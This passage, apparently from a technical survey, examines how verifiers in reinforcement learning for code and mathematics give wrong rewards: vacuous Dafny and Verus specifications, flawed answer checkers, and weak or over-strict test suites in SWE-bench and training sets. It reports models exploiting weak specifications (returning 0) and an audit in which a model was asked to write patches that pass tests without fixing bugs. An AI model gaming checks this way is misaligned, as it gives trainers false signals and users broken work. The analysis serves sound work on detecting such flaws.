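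*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured machine-written specifications more directly, using four systems that generated specifications and proofs for 762 Rust tasks. Only 42.3% of the 7,081 accepted files also passed checks for vacuity, agreement with a reference specification, and correct verdicts on sample inputs and outputs. Many of the others failed only because Verus couldn't prove that their specifications agreed with the reference, which doesn't show that they differed from it. About 24% of the accepted files had a concrete counterexample or a proof of vacuity. Complete vacuity was rare, at about 1.5%.

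Even this lower figure depends on the references, some of which were faulty. Wang and colleagues reviewed 61 suspicious-looking references and found likely defects in 36. One specification for the minimum of an array was missing the requirement that the result be an element of the array. Dropping the second `ensures` line from `Max` would create the same fault, and a program could then return the maximum plus one.

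*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write specifications for 581 Codeforces problems. Each specification was run on official tests and on inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, and the other two closed models did so on 57.8% and 51.1%. Some specifications failed because they didn't compile, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the model misunderstood the problem.

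Writing the code was often easier than writing the specification. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a wrong specification for 187 problems on which its programming could also be scored, but it solved 153 of them in Python. Asking a model to review the specifications helps only partly, as GPT-5.3-Codex approved 49 of 191 of its own specifications that the tests had shown to be wrong.

*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) reports the widest gap. Dafny accepted 99.1% of one system's answers to HumanEval, but only 1.9% had a proof that referred to a predicate or function defined by the specification. The 1.9% figure comes from a check of the text's structure, and code that fails this check may still be correct.

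### Theorems that state something else

The same problem arises when a model translates mathematics into Lean. Take the question "What is the smallest positive number divisible by 2 and 3?" If the Lean statement leaves out "smallest", both 6 and 12 have valid proofs. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) flags a statement as unfaithful when the question has one answer but Lean accepts proofs of two. In one experiment, the provers proved at least one answer for 46% of the statements and two for 5.4%, so this check flagged roughly one in eight of the provable statements. The true share of unfaithful statements may be higher, because some errors change the answer without permitting a second one, and the provers may fail to find the second proof.

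Better formalizing models did better. Only 1.8% of problems triggered the detector when GPT-5.6 Sol had written the statements.

Formal statements of research mathematics can go wrong in more ways. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports files that compiled even though they defined a technical term as "true", left out the theorem, or stated only one direction of an equivalence. Each new safeguard let through another kind of error, and the paper leaves open what share of statements are unfaithful overall. Human review is also imperfect. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a majority of human reviewers accepted a statement about an infinite sum, but a later check in Lean showed that it assumed more than the source did.

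Tests can catch some weak specifications before training. When Dafny verifies a call to a method, it uses only the method's specification and ignores its body. A test that calls `Sort` on [2, 1] and asserts that the result is [1, 2] therefore fails if the specification requires only that the output be in order, even if the body sorts correctly. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) found that such assertions consistently exposed weak postconditions, including some in methods that had verified. A few examples thus help check that the specification matches what its author meant, and the proof then covers all inputs.

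### When the prover gives up on correct code

A sound verifier can still reject correct programs. Wilf and colleagues note that this is unavoidable for a general-purpose language, because no automatic analysis can accept all correct programs and reject all incorrect ones. An SMT solver searches using heuristics and may stop without an answer.

The missing step can look trivial to a person. Silva and colleagues describe a case in which Dafny had established that two lists had the same length and the same element at every position, but didn't infer that the lists were equal. Adding an assertion solved the problem. So two rollouts with identical code can get different rewards because only one contains such an assertion.

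Whether this is a false negative depends on the task. If the task is to write a program and a proof that Dafny accepts, a file without the necessary hint is an incomplete answer. But if a file verifies on one machine and times out on another, its reward depends on the machine as well as on the task and the answer.

With a time limit, the result can again depend on how busy the machine is. Wang and colleagues first gave each proof attempt 20 seconds, then retried unfinished attempts with larger limits and recorded those that still didn't finish as unresolved rather than rejected. They also warn that another release of Verus may give different results in some cases. Even a change that doesn't affect meaning, such as renaming a variable, can alter a solver's search.

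A trainer can reduce the variation by fixing the versions of the verifier and the solver, and by limiting the number of operations the solver performs instead of its running time. The operation limit works like the step budget of a small language. Lean's tactics can also run out of time, but once they have produced a proof term, the kernel only has to check it.

### Self-play on verified Rust

Wilf and colleagues built a self-play system, PSV, around Verus. A proposer writes specifications and a solver writes Rust code with proofs, so Verus has the role that the Python executor has in the Absolute Zero Reasoner. The solver, a 3-billion-parameter model, makes ten attempts at each specification. The system keeps at most one verified solution per specification and trains a fresh copy of the original model on these solutions. It then shows the proposer earlier specifications, labelled by how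 often the solver succeeded, and prompts it to write new ones at four levels of difficulty.

Wilf and colleagues chose this method over GRPO because Verus rejects some correct programs. GRPO would make those programs less probable, whereas PSV leaves them out of the training data.

The table compares PSV with AlphaVerus, which uses worked examples in the prompt and no training, and with rejection fine-tuning (RFT), which trains on verified solutions but never proposes new problems. It gives the percentage of single attempts that passed verification. The starting problems are the specifications that training started with.

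| Test set | Starting problems | AlphaVerus | RFT | PSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny2Verus | Same set | 24.1 | 34.5 | 65.6 |
| MBPP | Dafny2Verus | 6.5 | 11.0 | 25.3 |
| HumanEval | Dafny2Verus | 7.2 | 11.0 | 16.2 |
| MBPP | Same set | 6.5 | 3.8 | 36.8 |
| HumanEval | Same set | 7.2 | 5.6 | 19.1 |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 9.6 times comes from the fourth row, where RFT did worse than AlphaVerus without any training. In that row the solver had also been trained on the test specifications, though not on human-written solutions. The second and third rows, where PSV scored about 2.3 and 1.5 times as high as RFT, are better evidence of general skill.

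Removing the verifier and training on all solutions reduced the scores in the first three rows to 31.8, 11.3 and 7.8. Removing the difficulty labels had a smaller effect, lowering the average over all the reported measures from 43.3 to 40.9. Showing the proposer the same fixed examples every time lowered it to 38.7. Increasing the number of proposals per round from 4,000 to 32,000 raised the score on Dafny2Verus from 59.5 to 74.3, but more proposals made no difference on HumanEval when training had started from Dafny2Verus.

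These experiments show that checking solutions matters a great deal, but because none of them used tests to do the checking, they don't show how much a proof adds over a good test suite.

Wilf and colleagues call their training signal "sound, non-exploitable". It is sound with respect to the specification, provided Verus has no relevant bug, and non-exploitable only in the same narrow sense. PSV filters proposed specifications by giving Verus a function whose body it doesn't check. This removes malformed specifications, which are more than half of those proposed, but can't detect weak ones. A sorting specification that requires only ordered output would pass, and a solution that returns an empty list could then enter the training data. The paper's example contrasting proofs with tests is a sorting function, and the caption describes its postcondition as saying that the output is sorted.

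Weak specifications probably do limited damage in PSV, because the solver sees no English description that the specification could contradict. Returning an empty list is a correct answer to the specification it was given, but not a useful one to learn from. The proposer also receives no reward, so nothing trains it to write specifications with loopholes. Wilf and colleagues don't report how many of the proposed specifications were weak. *Verus-SpecGym*, which three of them later worked on, states that nothing guarantees that a formal specification matches the user's intent.

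### Training on Dafny with weak specifications

Tan's tasks did include English descriptions, and the weak specifications changed what the reward measured. He trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 618 programming problems translated into Dafny and held back another 265. A program received 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it compiled but didn't verify, and 0 otherwise. The average reward on the held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

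Tan then read the model's answers to five of those problems at successive points in training. One problem asked for a packing calculation, but its postcondition required only a result of at least 0, and the model returned 0. Another specification contained a helper function that computed the remaining area of a farm, and the model called it. The second program gives the right answer, so it isn't a false positive, but rewarding it teaches the model little about programming. The held-out score didn't reveal either fault because the held-out problems came from the same source and had the same weaknesses. Five problems are too few to show how common the shortcuts were.

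For the next run, Tan started from a larger collection of 2,334 tasks. A language model rated each specification for faithfulness, difficulty and how much of the solution it gave away, and filtering on these ratings left 1,149 tasks. The held-out reward began at 0.003, rose to 0.247 at step 120 and fell to 0.097 by step 150.

These figures are average rewards and not pass rates, although the thesis's abstract calls the last one a pass rate. If a share p of programs verifies, the average reward R lies between p and p + 0.1(1 − p), so p lies between (R − 0.1)/0.9 and R:

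| Run | Step | Held-out reward | Possible share verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 430 (best) | 0.581 | 53% to 58% |
| Unfiltered | 500 (last) | 0.539 | 49% to 54% |
| Filtered | 120 (best) | 0.247 | 16% to 25% |
| Filtered | 150 (last) | 0.097 | 0% to 10% |

The late decline in the filtered run was therefore a loss of verified programs, not just of programs that compiled. The reward on the training tasks also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090, so the model hadn't just memorised them. Tan doesn't isolate the cause. The lower scores after filtering don't show that filtering harmed the model, because the two runs used different tasks and the filter had removed easy ones.

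The partial reward may have contributed to the trouble. Suppose that two of eight programs compile and none verifies. Those two get an advantage of about +1.73, the same as if they had verified and the other six had earned nothing. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between the reward of 0.1 for compiling and 1 for verifying, so in such groups the update pushes as hard towards code that only compiles as it would towards code that verifies.

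In a last run, Tan gave the model Dafny's error messages and up to four attempts per task. The share of held-out tasks solved within those attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. He had also switched to a model with 30 billion parameters and changed the reward, so the gain can't be attributed to the error messages. In the logged validation attempts, 87 of the 90 verified programs passed on the first try, so few of the successes involved a repair.

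## Comparing answers and testing programs

A proof covers every permitted input, but few training tasks come with the formal specification that a proof requires. Most verifiers instead compare the model's answer with a stored one or run its program on a set of tests. Either method can produce a wrong reward even when every run is repeatable.

### Four ways to compare a short answer

The verifier first has to find the answer in the model's response. Cheng and colleagues tell the model to put its final answer in a marked place, such as a box or a tag, and extract whatever is there. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which answer extraction alone shifted scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

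Text comparison checks whether two strings are identical, usually after removing spaces and standardising common notation. It rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects any correct answer written in a form the programmer didn't anticipate.

Numeric comparison turns both answers into numbers and allows a small difference. With a relative tolerance τ, it accepts the answer a for the reference r when

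$$|a - r| \le \tau\,|r|$$

A relative tolerance permits a larger difference when the reference r is larger, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ accepts off-by-one answers once r reaches 10,000. Near zero, the rule is too strict. If r is 0, it permits no difference, so a correct program that outputs 10⁻¹⁷ because of rounding error gets no reward. Adding an absolute tolerance solves this, but one of 10⁻⁶ would accept 0 when the right answer is 10⁻⁷.

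Symbolic comparison uses an algebra program to subtract one expression from the other and simplify the result. If the difference simplifies to zero, the expressions are equal. If it doesn't, the answer may still be correct, so *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) passes the rejected answers to three model judges and takes a majority vote. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) evaluates both expressions at sampled values and compares the numbers, which takes less computation. Agreement at a few points doesn't prove that the expressions are equal. The square root of x² equals x for every positive x but not for any negative x, so a checker that samples only positive numbers would treat the two as equal.

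These three methods give different verdicts on quite ordinary answers:

| Expected | Answer | Correct? | Text | Number within 0.01% | Symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2/4 | Yes, unless the task requires lowest terms | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | No | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| x² − 1 | (x − 1)(x + 1) | Yes | Rejects | No verdict | Accepts |
| {1, 2} | {2, 1} | Yes | Rejects | No verdict | Accepts if it reads both as sets |
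| 500 m | 0.5 km | Yes | Rejects | Rejects if it drops the units | Accepts if it can convert units |

Dropping the units would also make a checker accept 500 km for 500 m.

A verifier that compares sets or lists needs a rule for which answers count as the same. The solutions of an equation form a set, so their order doesn't matter, but a sorted list has to be in order. Comparing answers as sets ignores repetitions, so it would wrongly accept {2, 3} as the prime factorization of 12, which is {2, 2, 3}. The notation (1, 2) can mean a point or an interval. The answer alone doesn't show which comparison is right, so the task's author has to record what kind of object the answer is.

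The fourth method is a model judge, a language model that reads the question, the reference and the answer and decides whether the answer matches the reference. It can convert kilometres and recognise "one half" without special code. Its errors are harder to predict, and Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approved a response that was just a colon.

### Python's rules of equality

Comparing answers as Python values, as the Absolute Zero Reasoner does, handles the order of a set correctly but brings in some rules that a task's author may not expect:

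```
{1, 2} == {2, 1}                  True
[1, 2] == [2, 1]                  False
True == 1                         True
float("nan") == float("nan")      False
```

The third line can hide a real mistake. Suppose a task asks how many prime numbers a list contains, and every test list contains either one prime or none. A program that returns `True` if the list contains a prime and `False` otherwise passes every test, because `True` equals 1 and `False` equals 0. The verifier could also compare types, but it would then reject 2.0 when the expected answer is 2, and a NumPy integer when the expected answer is an ordinary Python integer.

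NaN can make a checker reject correct answers or accept wrong ones, because every ordering comparison with NaN is false in Python. A checker that accepts an answer when its difference from the expected value is at most the tolerance rejects NaN even where NaN is the right answer. A checker that rejects an answer when the difference is greater than the tolerance accepts NaN in place of any number. The two rules are equivalent for ordinary numbers. Testing for NaN before the comparison avoids both errors.

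### How often checkers reject correct answers

To measure false negatives, someone normally has to decide which of the rejected answers were correct. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoids this step by rewriting the reference answer in ways that can't change its meaning, such as adding a space or doubling the top and bottom of a fraction, so any rejection is an error. She applied 43 kinds of rewriting, including some that do change the meaning, to 4,990 answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four widely used checkers.

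Two of the checkers are settings of the math-verify library. One reads LaTeX, the notation in which models usually write formulas, and the other reads plain expressions. The third checker standardises the text of answers before comparing them. The fourth tries comparing answers as text, then as numbers, then symbolically.

| Checker | Accepted, among forms it claims to handle | Accepted, among all 31,266 rewrites |
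|---|---|---|
| math-verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| math-verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | about 42% |
| Standardised text | 95.2% | about 87% |
| Text, number, symbolic | 87.3% | 87.3% |

The last column is calculated from Xin's counts. She describes the 53.8% to 95.2% range as coming from identical inputs, but the first column leaves out the answer forms each checker isn't meant to handle. Text comparison leads only because it isn't scored on sets and unreduced fractions, all of which it rejects. When these are included, it does no better than the fourth checker.

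Most of the failures had little to do with mathematics. In the LaTeX setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. This setting accepted the LaTeX for one half but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop, and it rejected 37.5% of the rewritten sets. The text checker rejected 35.1% of the rewritten square roots and 25.4% of one group of rewritten fractions and decimals.

The fourth checker never rejected a correct answer, but it crashed or timed out on 12.7% of the rewrites, including every set and every unreduced fraction. Xin counts these cases separately, because a checker that crashes on all inputs would otherwise appear to have no false positives. This checker also made the off-by-one errors that Gupta and Joshi report. It accepted all 206 off-by-one answers where the reference was 10,000 or more and none of the 1,081 where it was smaller, a threshold that the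 average false positive rate of 16% doesn't show.

Whether a checker accepted answers with units or percent signs depended on unstated conventions. The LaTeX setting accepted all answers with an added unit, and the plain setting accepted half. The LaTeX setting also accepted all 20 answers with a percent sign, while two other checkers accepted none. Xin doesn't count these differences as defects, because each checker behaved as designed.

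Her percentages aren't error rates for training, since models don't produce all these rewrites equally often. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct model-written answers in mathematics on average, but only 35% to 58% in general science. Nearly all the mathematics answers the checkers accept are correct.

The false negative rate can be much higher when most answers are wrong. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) estimates that a strict symbolic checker wrongly rejected an answer, or used a defective reference, in about 8.7% of all responses, or 10.5% of those it rejected. It therefore rejected about 83% of all responses (8.7/10.5). If the 17% it accepted and the disputed 8.7% were all correct, it rejected about a third of the correct answers.

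Replacing the rules with a model judge doesn't necessarily help. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on the 500 problems of MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A model judge rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Other judges err more by rejecting correct answers. One reward model rejected 39.2% of them but accepted only 2% of wrong answers.

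*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) reports far better results for a judge with a detailed set of instructions. The judge made three errors in 473 constructed cases, all from accepting an empty answer. One line of code that rejects empty answers before they reach the judge would have prevented them. But the cases were simple, involving option letters, off-by-one integers and changes of notation, so this result doesn't contradict the worse ones on real responses.

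### Restricting the format

The trainer can choose questions whose answers are easy to compare instead of building a better checker. For example, answers in the AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The checker only has to handle details such as leading zeros, so that 042 counts as 42.

Problems with other kinds of answers can be adapted to this format, but a wrong answer may then be marked correct. If the answer is a fraction p/q in lowest terms, the task can ask for p + q. The correct fraction 1/4 then gives 5, but so does the wrong fraction 2/3. Such overlaps rarely matter in a contest, but they are false positives if the trainer wants to reward only the right fraction.

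Multiple choice makes checking even easier, but it also makes guessing much more likely to succeed. If a model picks among four options at random, about 90% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one correct answer (1 − 0.75⁸), and that lucky guess is rewarded. If the model instead guesses random integers from 0 to 999, only 0.8% of groups contain a correct answer.

Restricting answers to an integer or a letter also rules out tasks that ask for proofs, explanations, general formulas or an example with some property. Asking how many solutions exist, instead of asking for one, turns a search problem into a counting problem. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared training with rule-based and model-based verifiers and found that the choice mattered most for answers that are hard to check, and less on a collection of contest problems with mostly numerical answers. Experiments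 on such collections may therefore make rule-based checking look more adequate than it is for mathematics in general.

### Programs with several valid outputs

A coding task often has a similar problem when it permits more than one output:

```
Task:      print two entries of the list that add up to 10.
Input:     3 5 7 6 4
Reference: 3 7
Answer:    6 4
```

The answer is correct, but comparison with the reference rejects it. For such tasks, programming contests use a problem-specific checker, or special judge, which checks the output against the task's conditions, like the property test for a puzzle. Here the checker has to confirm that the numbers are two different entries of the list and add up to 10.

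If a task asks for the best solution, the checker also needs the reference. It checks that the contestant's solution is valid and reaches the optimal value given by the reference. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) reports that of 39 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, 33 had a unique output and six needed their own checker.

*ScaleBox* measured this on a larger scale, using a language model to classify 34,757 Python problems. The model marked 14.57% as needing a special checker, about four fifths of them because they permit several outputs and the rest because they need a numerical tolerance. Under exact matching, 59.01% of the reference solutions for these problems failed their own tests. This can happen when the stored output came from a different correct program.

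Some of those failures could also mean that the reference solution is wrong. Of the 26,000 problems that the developers selected for training, about 2,800 needed a special checker. In about 1,200 of them, the reference solution failed exact matching but passed a checker written for the problem.

Writing thousands of checkers by hand is impractical, so *ScaleBox* has a language model write them. Each checker has to accept the reference solution and reject empty or known-wrong outputs, or the model tries again. To save time, the sandbox runs the checker only when ordinary matching fails. *AutoCode* (2025) instead has a model write three candidate checkers and 40 test cases with expected verdicts, then keeps the checker that does best on those cases.

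*ScaleBox* compared generated checkers with human-written ones on 27 difficult contest problems, using 269 correct and 260 incorrect programs. Depending on the model that wrote them, the generated checkers accepted 90.0% to 96.3% of the correct programs and 11.5% to 15.8% of the incorrect ones. They fix many false negatives, but their false positive rate is serious on hard tasks where most rollouts are wrong. Human-written checkers can also be unreliable. *CodeHacker* (2026) used refined checkers for 1,000 contest problems because the originals were weak enough to give false verdicts.

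To test the effect on training, the developers trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with and without the generated checkers. The table gives the percentage of attempts that solved a problem in two editions of LiveCodeBench:

| Training problems | Reward | Edition 5 | Edition 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 25.09 | 27.21 |
| The 1,200 problems above | Exact match | 27.24 | 27.94 |
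| The 1,200 problems above | Special checkers | 33.15 | 32.35 |
| All 26,000 | Exact match | 37.19 | 34.12 |
| All 26,000 | Special checkers | 38.17 | 36.03 |

The gain of almost 6 points on the small set is an extreme case, because the developers chose the problems on which exact matching had rejected the reference solution. On the full set, the special checkers added 0.98 and 1.91 points, or about three more solved problems in each edition. Differences this small could be due to chance, although both are in the expected direction.

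### Tests that accept too much or too little

Even if every output has only one correct value, someone has to choose which inputs to test and how to call the program. A test suite is too weak if some program outside C(x), the set of correct answers, passes it, and too strict if some program in C(x) fails it. A suite can be both at once. For example, tests for a program that finds the second-largest number in a list might use only three-number lists, where a program that returns the second-smallest number also passes, and might require an error message that the task never mentions when the list is empty.

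Adding tests reduces the number of wrong programs that pass, but it can also cause correct programs to fail. Gupta and Joshi report that expanding HumanEval to 80 times as many tests lowered models' measured pass rates by up to 19.3% to 28.9%. On MBPP, 15.3% of one base model's programs passed the original tests but failed an extended set. Inspection showed that only about half of such programs were wrong.

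### Rajan's audit of weak tests

In software repair, the test suite usually comes from the project itself. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examines how many such suites accept a wrong patch, using 49 tasks from two of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. For each task, a language model saw the bug report, the relevant tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, then wrote up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug.

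A patch that passed the tests wasn't necessarily wrong, because the model sometimes wrote the real fix by accident. Rajan therefore compared each passing patch with the reference, first as text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. He counted a task as faulty if at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference. An earlier version of the audit, without this comparison, had put the rate of faulty tasks at 28.6%, but three of the 14 tasks counted as faulty turned out to accept only the real fix.

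| Model that wrote the patches | Any difference from the reference | Difference on an input described in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% of tasks | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference excerpt | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last two rows are averages of three runs. A stronger model finds more gaps in the same tests, so these figures depend on the model as well as the benchmark. The right-hand column is more reliable, because a patch can differ from the reference on an unrelated input and still be a valid fix. In an even smaller sample from R2E-Gym, a set of training tasks, the tests accepted a wrong patch on between 2 and 4 of 16 tasks.

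Rajan also tried to repair the test suites. A model wrote 111 new tests for 11 tasks, and he ran each on the task's official solution. Of the 105 that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed. The failing tests he examined had plain bugs, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that contradicted the function's documented behaviour.

Asking a model whether the new tests worked was also unreliable. In a run without the check on the reference patch, the judge marked 7 of the 8 tasks with real faults as repaired, but execution confirmed only one. A useful new test has to pass on the reference patch and fail on the wrong one, which is easy to check by running it on both. A test that meets both conditions might still reject another correct patch, because the reference is only one member of C(x).

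For tasks that produce data instead of code, Rajan tested graders on outputs that should all fail, which complements Xin's use of rewrites that should all pass. He took the reference outputs of 40 scientific tasks and damaged them in 780 known ways, for instance by scaling them or inserting NaN. Thirty-five graders accepted no clearly wrong output. One of the others checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full reward when every location was NaN.

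### OpenAI's audits of over-strict tests

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to exclude problems with unfair tests. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of these problems, which OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138.

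Reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks they examined. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation that the task didn't specify. In 18.8%, the tests checked functions that the description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other faults.

One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type annotations. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name not given in the description, so a correct patch fails if it gives the function any other name. In another task, the original change fixed three bugs in a function in the algebra library SymPy. The task description includes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

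The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones its model often failed and so the most likely to have impossible tests. The faulty problems make up about 16% of all 500, but the true share could be higher because the audit didn't cover the other 362. The audit was also a poor way to find weak tests, since these tend to make tasks easier and the model would fail them less often.

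OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing it as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Software agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, with five engineers per task, the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

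This audit covered weak tests, over-strict tests, and incomplete or misleading descriptions. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Excluding these tasks leaves 23% to 25% of the benchmark as unfairly hard. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full set, estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable, which is fairly close.

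OpenAI says the tests are too strict because developers write them to validate a particular pull request (a proposed change to a project), often after a long discussion with colleagues. The developers have no reason to make the tests accept every other way of solving the problem.

Repair takes a lot of work and doesn't remove every fault. According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of the 731 tasks. In the new version, he still found tests that accepted a wrong patch in 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

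### From benchmarks to training tasks

Apart from Rajan's small R2E-Gym sample, these audits examined benchmarks, and their rates don't transfer directly to training sets. OpenAI's first sample consisted of unusually hard tasks, and Rajan's model was trying to write wrong patches. Models in training usually don't see the tests or any part of the reference.

The causes of the faults do carry over to training tasks built from the same kind of material. R2E-Gym, for example, uses real changes from open-source projects as its references. SWE-smith, another training set, instead uses working code with bugs inserted, so its tests should not depend on the name of a new function. But a language model writes its bug reports, and these can disagree with the reference.

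An over-strict test has no effect on training if every rollout fails it, but it does harm if one passes by luck. Suppose all eight rollouts fix the diagram tool correctly, and one happens to call its function `get_annotation`, the name the test requires. That rollout dominates the update because it is the only success in its group, so training reinforces the choice of name. A model that remembers the original project is more likely to pass such a test. OpenAI describes a similar task in which GPT-5.2 recalled a required but unmentioned parameter from the project's release notes.

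Rajan measured how often weak tests let wrong patches into training data. SWE-smith had released 5,016 records of a model's attempts at its tasks and used them to train another model. It kept these attempts because their patches passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the patches that differed in wording from the reference patch. On an input described in the bug report, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference, but a model that reviewed the differences judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong. A second model agreed on most of these and identified others, bringing the share judged wrong by either model to 10.5%. No person checked the models' judgments.

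The same procedure gave 5.4% for 485 patches from R2E-Gym's training data, and a similar one gave 2.3% for 384 successful rollouts from Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces collection. These rates are much lower than those for deliberately wrong patches, but Rajan tried only a few inputs, which probably missed some wrong fixes.

Some of the differences pointed to faults in the tasks. In 15 cases from SWE-smith, the model's patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference patch did. In two cases from Open-SWE-Traces, the tests checked only unrelated work from the same pull request, so a patch that ignored the reported bug got the full reward.

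## Filtering out ambiguous tasks before training

People could find many of these faults by reading every task, but this would take too long. At the pace of the SWE-bench Pro repairs, about 50 minutes per task, the 14,399 command-line tasks in TMax would take about 12,000 hours, or roughly six years of one person's work. In a large training run, even a rare fault can produce many wrong rewards. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks of reinforcement learning, so a fault affecting 1% of them would mean more than a million wrong rewards. Trainers therefore use programs and models for most of the filtering, and people check samples.

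The five steps below combine checks from several systems. One flawed TMax task will go through all of them. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, describe how a model failed it while doing what the text asked:

```
Task:   connect port 8080 to the supplied server, write a validator for
        CSV files, and start the services. The system must accept clean
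        files and reject malformed ones.
Server: accepts a file only as a form upload, in a field named "file".
Test:   sends a clean file as raw data and expects the status "success".
```

The server returns an error for raw data, so the model failed one of the four tests and got a reward of 0. Like other overly strict tests, the failed test could also reinforce a lucky success, such as a rollout that rewrites the supplied server to accept raw data.

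### The untouched start and the reference solution

The first step runs the verifier twice, once before anyone has touched the environment and once after the reference solution. *UI-Mate* (Tencent Hy Frontier Team, 2026), which describes an agent that operates desktop software from screenshots, requires of every training task that

$$R(\mathcal{E}_0) = 0, \qquad R(\mathcal{E}^*) = 1$$

where E₀ is the starting state and E* is a completed state that the task's generator can reach. The first condition catches tests that pass before any work has been done, for example because the required file already exists. The second catches missing dependencies and tests that reject their own solution. The rule also removes a few sound tasks, since the right response to "delete all files older than a year" is to do nothing if there are none.

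A task can still pass if the reference and the verifier share an error, as with the reference that returned the second-smallest number. *UI-Mate* reduces this risk by splitting the work between two agents. One builds the environment and the completed state, and the other writes the verifier from the task description without seeing how the first reached that state. Both agents can still misread a vague sentence in the same way. The developers treat the invariant only as a precondition for further checks.

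In *Explorer-Zero*, the second condition holds almost automatically. The proposer carries out its own task, and the state it reaches becomes the reference. This proves that the state is reachable, but not that the text describes it. Another rule requires every application or object named in the text to appear in the proposer's actions, but it doesn't require the text to mention everything the proposer did. If the proposer adds a song to a playlist and also marks it as a favourite, but mentions only the playlist, a solver that follows the text could end in a state that doesn't match the reference.

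The reference solution reveals the fault in the upload task only if it leaves the server unchanged and therefore fails the test. If it changes the server, it passes, and the task moves on with a requirement that its text never mentions.

### Repeated runs

The second step is to look for verdicts that change. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had to be especially strict about this in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* because their training method restarts a coding rollout from the middle, tries a different action and compares the two final rewards. A flaky test could make one action look better than the other when it wasn't.

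They ran each task's reference patch three times in separate sandboxes, changing the random seed and shuffling the tests, and kept the task only if all three runs gave the same results. This removed 166 of 2,438 candidate tasks from SWE-Gym (6.8%) and 9.4% of the candidates from SWE-rebench, a similar collection. Most of the rejected SWE-Gym tasks depended on the order of a set, the hash seed or the time zone.

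Three runs under deliberately varied conditions can catch faults, such as dependence on the hash seed, that AZR's two calls within one process would miss. They can still miss rare failures; by the repeated-run formula, a test suite that fails one run in ten passes all three runs 73% of the time. The rule as Li and colleagues state it also requires only identical results, so a reference patch that fails the same way three times would satisfy it, and the first step has to remove such tasks.

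Some of the 166 tasks could probably have stayed. Fixing the hash seed and the time zone makes the test results repeatable, but a correct solution that produces a set in a different order may then fail every time. Rewriting the test to ignore the order would be better but takes more work.

The filter also provides little information about other solutions, which may run different code or request different web pages than the reference does. Li and colleagues record network replies while the reference runs, and exclude a task if a later request matches none of the recordings. Whether a task is kept can therefore depend on how one particular solution used the network. Even with these measures, some tests still depend on the order in which the system lists files.

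The upload task passes this step easily, because the server returns the same error on every run.

### Other correct solutions and known wrong ones

A verifier that accepts its reference solution may still reject every other correct solution, or accept nearly anything. The third step therefore needs more examples of both correct and incorrect solutions.

*Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) builds part of this filtering into the task format. In its Code-as-Task format, a model explores an environment such as a simulated online shop, then writes an instruction and, in code, a verification function, an example solution and three failure cases. The system keeps the task only if the example solution passes the verification function and all three failure cases fail it.

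How strong this check is depends on the environment. For calculation tasks, the verification function compares the final answer with a stored one, so the three failure cases add almost nothing, because any wrong answer would fail. The example solution is a stronger test because its tool calls have to produce the stored answer. In all the environments, one model writes all four parts and supplies only one correct solution, so a function that wrongly rejects other correct solutions can still pass the filter.

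Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 800 of these tasks, using only the model's own successful attempts. Its average success rate on four sets of existing tasks rose from 12.0% to 23.5%, compared with 12.9% for PAE, an earlier method that also generates its own tasks. More than half of the gain came from web browsing, where the rate rose from 16.2% to 44.9%.

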